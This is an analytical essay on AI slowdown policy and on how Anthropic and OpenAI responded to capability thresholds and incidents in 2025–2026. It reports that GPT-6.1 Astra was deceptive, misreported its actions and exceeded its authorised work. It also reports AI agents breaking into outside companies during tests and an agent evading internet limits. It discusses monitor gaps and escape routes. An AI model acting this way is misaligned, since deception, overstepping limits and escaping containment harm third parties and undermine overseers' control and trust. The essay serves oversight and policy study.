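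ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese AI would probably slow down too. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They learn from American models, published methods and sometimes theft, so they have less to copy when American companies slow down. Restrictions on research would still shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it.

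This is a good answer for a delay of a few months, but a poor one for the much longer slowdown that some critics want. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that deal. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further with a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

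Others worry more about who enforces the limit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure because Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but doesn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects rules for large developers to let those companies shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

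Amodei answers that officials should follow a well-defined administrative process when they block a model. Lifland doubts that such a process can remove disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but he would still rather have governments decide than let companies weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

A simpler rule would give officials less to decide. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that rules based on assessed risk would be ideal if governments applied them well, but that they are less robust to malice or incompetence because they are subjective. An official has little room to abuse a published compute cap or a fixed 60-day wait. In Amodei's plan, officials' discretion lies mainly in their powers to block models and to extend the wait without a set limit. Congress could limit the wait to, say, 180 days and require a new vote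 for anything longer.

The objection about newcomers is weaker for a waiting period than for a licence. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, and a wait costs little in legal fees. If the law compared each new model with the best in the industry, the leader would have to wait but a newcomer catching up would not. If it compared each model with the company's own previous model, all the frontier companies would wait and their ranking would stay much the same.

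## What happened when developers reached a threshold

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released several models that were near or over one of their own thresholds. They also stopped work several times because something had gone wrong. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own posts, which the press largely repeats, so the record leaves out any crossing that a company did not disclose.

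### Precautionary ratings in 2025 and early 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it could not determine whether the model had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model knew more about these weapons than its predecessors, but tests did not establish whether it could substantially help someone build one. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to apply the ASL-3 standard as a precaution in doubtful cases, so it added filters that screen conversations for weapons-related requests and tightened security for the model's weights. Anthropic announced the model and the safeguards together and gave no figure for any delay. It said it might relax the safeguards if further tests showed the model was below the threshold, but it released later models, including Claude Opus 4.5, under the same standard.

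OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company had no firm evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High tier and launched the product with extra refusal training and monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had already explained in June 2025 how it was strengthening safeguards as its models approached the biological threshold.

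The coding model GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February 2026 and was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

All three models went on sale with extra safeguards, and neither company gave a figure for the cost. The thresholds may have worked as intended, with the safeguards ready in time, or each company may have waited until its safeguards were ready before announcing the rating. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because the companies chose the dates. The June notice is some evidence for the first, at least in biology.

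Neither company appears to have reversed any of these ratings. Once a developer is selling a stronger successor with the same safeguards, it has little reason to spend money proving that the older model never needed them.

### Two cyber models in April 2026

GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both completed AISI's 32-step simulated cyberattack in April 2026, and Mythos Preview did so more often. GPT-5.5 fell under OpenAI's High tier for cyber capabilities, so the company needed safeguards against misuse before releasing it. Anthropic had no tier for cyber capabilities.

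Anthropic was nevertheless stricter than OpenAI. It gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with filters and offered less restricted models to vetted users. In illustrative figures from Anterola and colleagues, the expected harm from vetted access is less than a hundredth of that from public access with filters.

A formal tier was not necessary for a strict response and did not guarantee one. Anthropic's strict response is somewhat reassuring about its judgement, but it is a poor argument against thresholds, because no commitment prevented Anthropic from selling the model to everyone the following week.

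### The Hugging Face incident and the summer pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI acted before it had a capability rating. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran code during training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and announced this on 18 August, after the pause had ended. The company has not given exact dates, but the computing records in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggest that the pause began soon after the shutdown. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued,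 as did work on products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI says the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figures for either. Staff reviewed each type of work separately and restarted it once it met the new requirements, beginning with safety and alignment research. The company wrote those requirements itself and decided when the work met them.

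Astra was the first model to be rated Critical, and OpenAI says it was not involved in the break-in, so a tripwire at the Critical level would not have prevented the incident. The High tier was more relevant because it required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. But OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or test in which a model used tools. The company believes the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the attack, which suggests that customers used the models under stronger safeguards than its own researchers did.

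After reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations, KTVU reports. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. As at OpenAI, the reason was that containment had failed during testing, which would have justified the response even without a higher capability score.

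### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was still rebuilding its research systems when it received new test results for Astra. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model could take actions. It also expanded its safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

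The evidence became stronger over the next three weeks. Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and found two unknown flaws while taking it. In separate assessments led by experts, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

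OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The published examples cover only a browser and an operating system, so the company seems to have read the framework's vague word "many" cautiously.

The table sets out what OpenAI stopped during these weeks. Some of the work had more than one reason to stop.

| Activity | Stopped or held back | Resumed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
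| Service that runs code during training | 20 July | Soon afterwards, with restrictions | Incident |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | After the incident, exact date unpublished | After two weeks | Incident |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | 7 August | Case by case; much of it still paused on 18 August | Threshold |
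| Largest planned reinforcement learning run, for a future version of Astra | On hold by 18 August | 28 August | Both |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Exact date unpublished | Still on hold on 1 September | New safety requirements |

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. Its framework requires a halt at Critical, but the halt had no time to take effect because the company rated the model Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient for release in the same post. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. The launch came 27 days after the first warning.

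OpenAI based its case for release on tests of the safeguards as well as the model. It reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with further filters behind the refusals. The company also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident by giving models very hard or impossible tasks and a tempting way to cheat. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never tried. How reassuring Astra's result is depends on the number of tests. If there were 50, a model that tries to break in 6 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of never trying.

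OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to add Daybreak Blue customers later. It warned other users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the developer interface stops.

The pause disrupted OpenAI's research less than the list of paused work suggests. OpenAI reported that in the week after 7 August, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. The increase offset about 85 per cent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the computing for reinforcement learning, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

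Researchers had moved to other models. This is no problem if a tripwire is meant to keep a dangerous model inside secure systems, but if it is meant to give defenders more time, a rule that applies to one model will achieve little while the company can use the same chips to improve another. The July shutdown affected a service that many projects shared, and OpenAI reports that it caused a sharp fall in reinforcement learning overall.

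OpenAI had a fairly long warning period, with about six months between the first High rating in cyber and the announcement that it could not rule out Critical. The company strengthened its safeguards with each release during that time but did not publish a Critical standard. A wide tolerance band is of limited use unless the developer has to finish its preparations before a model reaches the top of the band.

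### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the limits on its internet access and contacted a public chatbot while trying to answer a difficult search question. OpenAI attributed its pause in training to this incident, although KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to a different set of incidents.

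The rule at stake was an assumption in OpenAI's safety case for the training run. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the safety case as assuming that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did raise an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

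A month earlier, OpenAI had described a much faster procedure for the most serious alerts, in which staff were to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The September alert may not have had that priority, but the episode shows how much can go wrong between a working trigger and the response.

OpenAI first stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided to resume this work only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further red-teaming. It also decided never to resume training the model involved.

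The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws and several ways out, which the company says it fixed. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a harder route existed.

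OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had published weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Their review was separate from the September repairs, but the public had only OpenAI's word that either set of fixes worked.

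OpenAI later said that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether other developers were following comparable standards. It did not estimate the cost. The summer and September pauses together took up about 25 of the 73 days from 20 July to 1 October. But they covered different work, and research continued throughout.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The next version of Astra failed a test of behaviour. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond its authorised work without checking first.

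On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company has published no level of deception or unauthorised action that would keep a model off the market, so outsiders cannot check how close the decision was. OpenAI kept the underlying model for more reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The restriction on this version therefore never ended. By December, AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

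Less than four weeks before the cancellation, OpenAI had described the original Astra as its most aligned model to date. Developers can usually assume that a successor will be at least as capable as the previous model, but not that it will behave as well, so good results for one version are weak grounds for relaxing the checks on the next.

A restriction triggered by a behaviour threshold can also be lifted more naturally than one triggered by a capability threshold, because more training may make a model more honest or more careful about permissions. The developer can then repeat the same tests and remove the restriction if the model passes.

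### What set off each response

The table separates thresholds written in advance from events and from decisions that rested on the company's judgement.

| Case | What set off the response | Written in advance? | Main response | Known delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out the weapons threshold | Yes | Released with ASL-3 safeguards | No figure |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Precautionary High rating in biology | Yes | Released with extra safeguards | No figure |
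| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Precautionary High rating in cyber | Yes | Released with extra safeguards | No figure |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | High rating in cyber | Yes | Released with filters | No figure |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic's own judgement | No | About 40 organisations given access | No general release at launch |
| OpenAI's summer pause, 2026 | Hugging Face incident | No | Reinforcement learning stopped on the latest models | Two weeks, longer for some runs |
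| Anthropic's summer pauses, 2026 | Break-ins during tests | No | External cyber tests and riskier training stopped | Several weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Could not rule out Critical in cyber, then confirmed it | Yes | Some internal work paused, cyber access limited | 27 days from warning to release |
| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | Agent reached the internet | The assumption was, the wider pause was not | Training, tests and tool use stopped for the most capable models | 11 days |
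| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Failed behaviour tests | No published level | Launch cancelled | Never released |

The written thresholds mostly led to better safeguards at release, while the broadest stops in training followed events. A good tripwire gives a developer time to prepare, and outsiders see no delay if the preparation finishes on schedule, so this pattern doesn't show that tripwires don't work. There are also only ten cases, seven of them from one company, and they are not independent. For example, OpenAI might have paused less work on Astra in August if Hugging Face had not just shown how its controls could fail.

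The thresholds concerned what a model could do, while the incidents exposed faults in the systems that were supposed to contain it. A model well below the highest capability tier can exploit such a fault, so developers need tripwires for failed controls as well as for dangerous capabilities.

These can have a warning level and an action level too. OpenAI's controls blocked several attempts by the agent in the September incident before it got out, according to Business Standard. A developer could treat a blocked attempt as the warning level, which would require someone to review the run. A successful escape could be the action level, which would require staff to stop that run, and any other run that relied on the same control, within 30 minutes. Stopping at every blocked attempt would probably be too strict, because it would have halted more than half the runs with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's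 recreation of the Hugging Face test.

The rule should also specify who can end the pause. OpenAI's two conditions for resuming in September were sensible, but the company itself judged whether it had met them, under commercial pressure to restart. It could have asked outside testers to try to reproduce the escape before training resumed. That might have added days to the pause, but the public would have had some independent evidence that the repair worked.

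An event can trigger a duty only if somebody notices it. Hugging Face found the July intrusion in its own systems, and Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing old test records. KTVU reports that Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. A 30-minute rule would not work with a four-month delay, so developers would need to check their test records routinely rather than wait for a victim or a journalist to ask.
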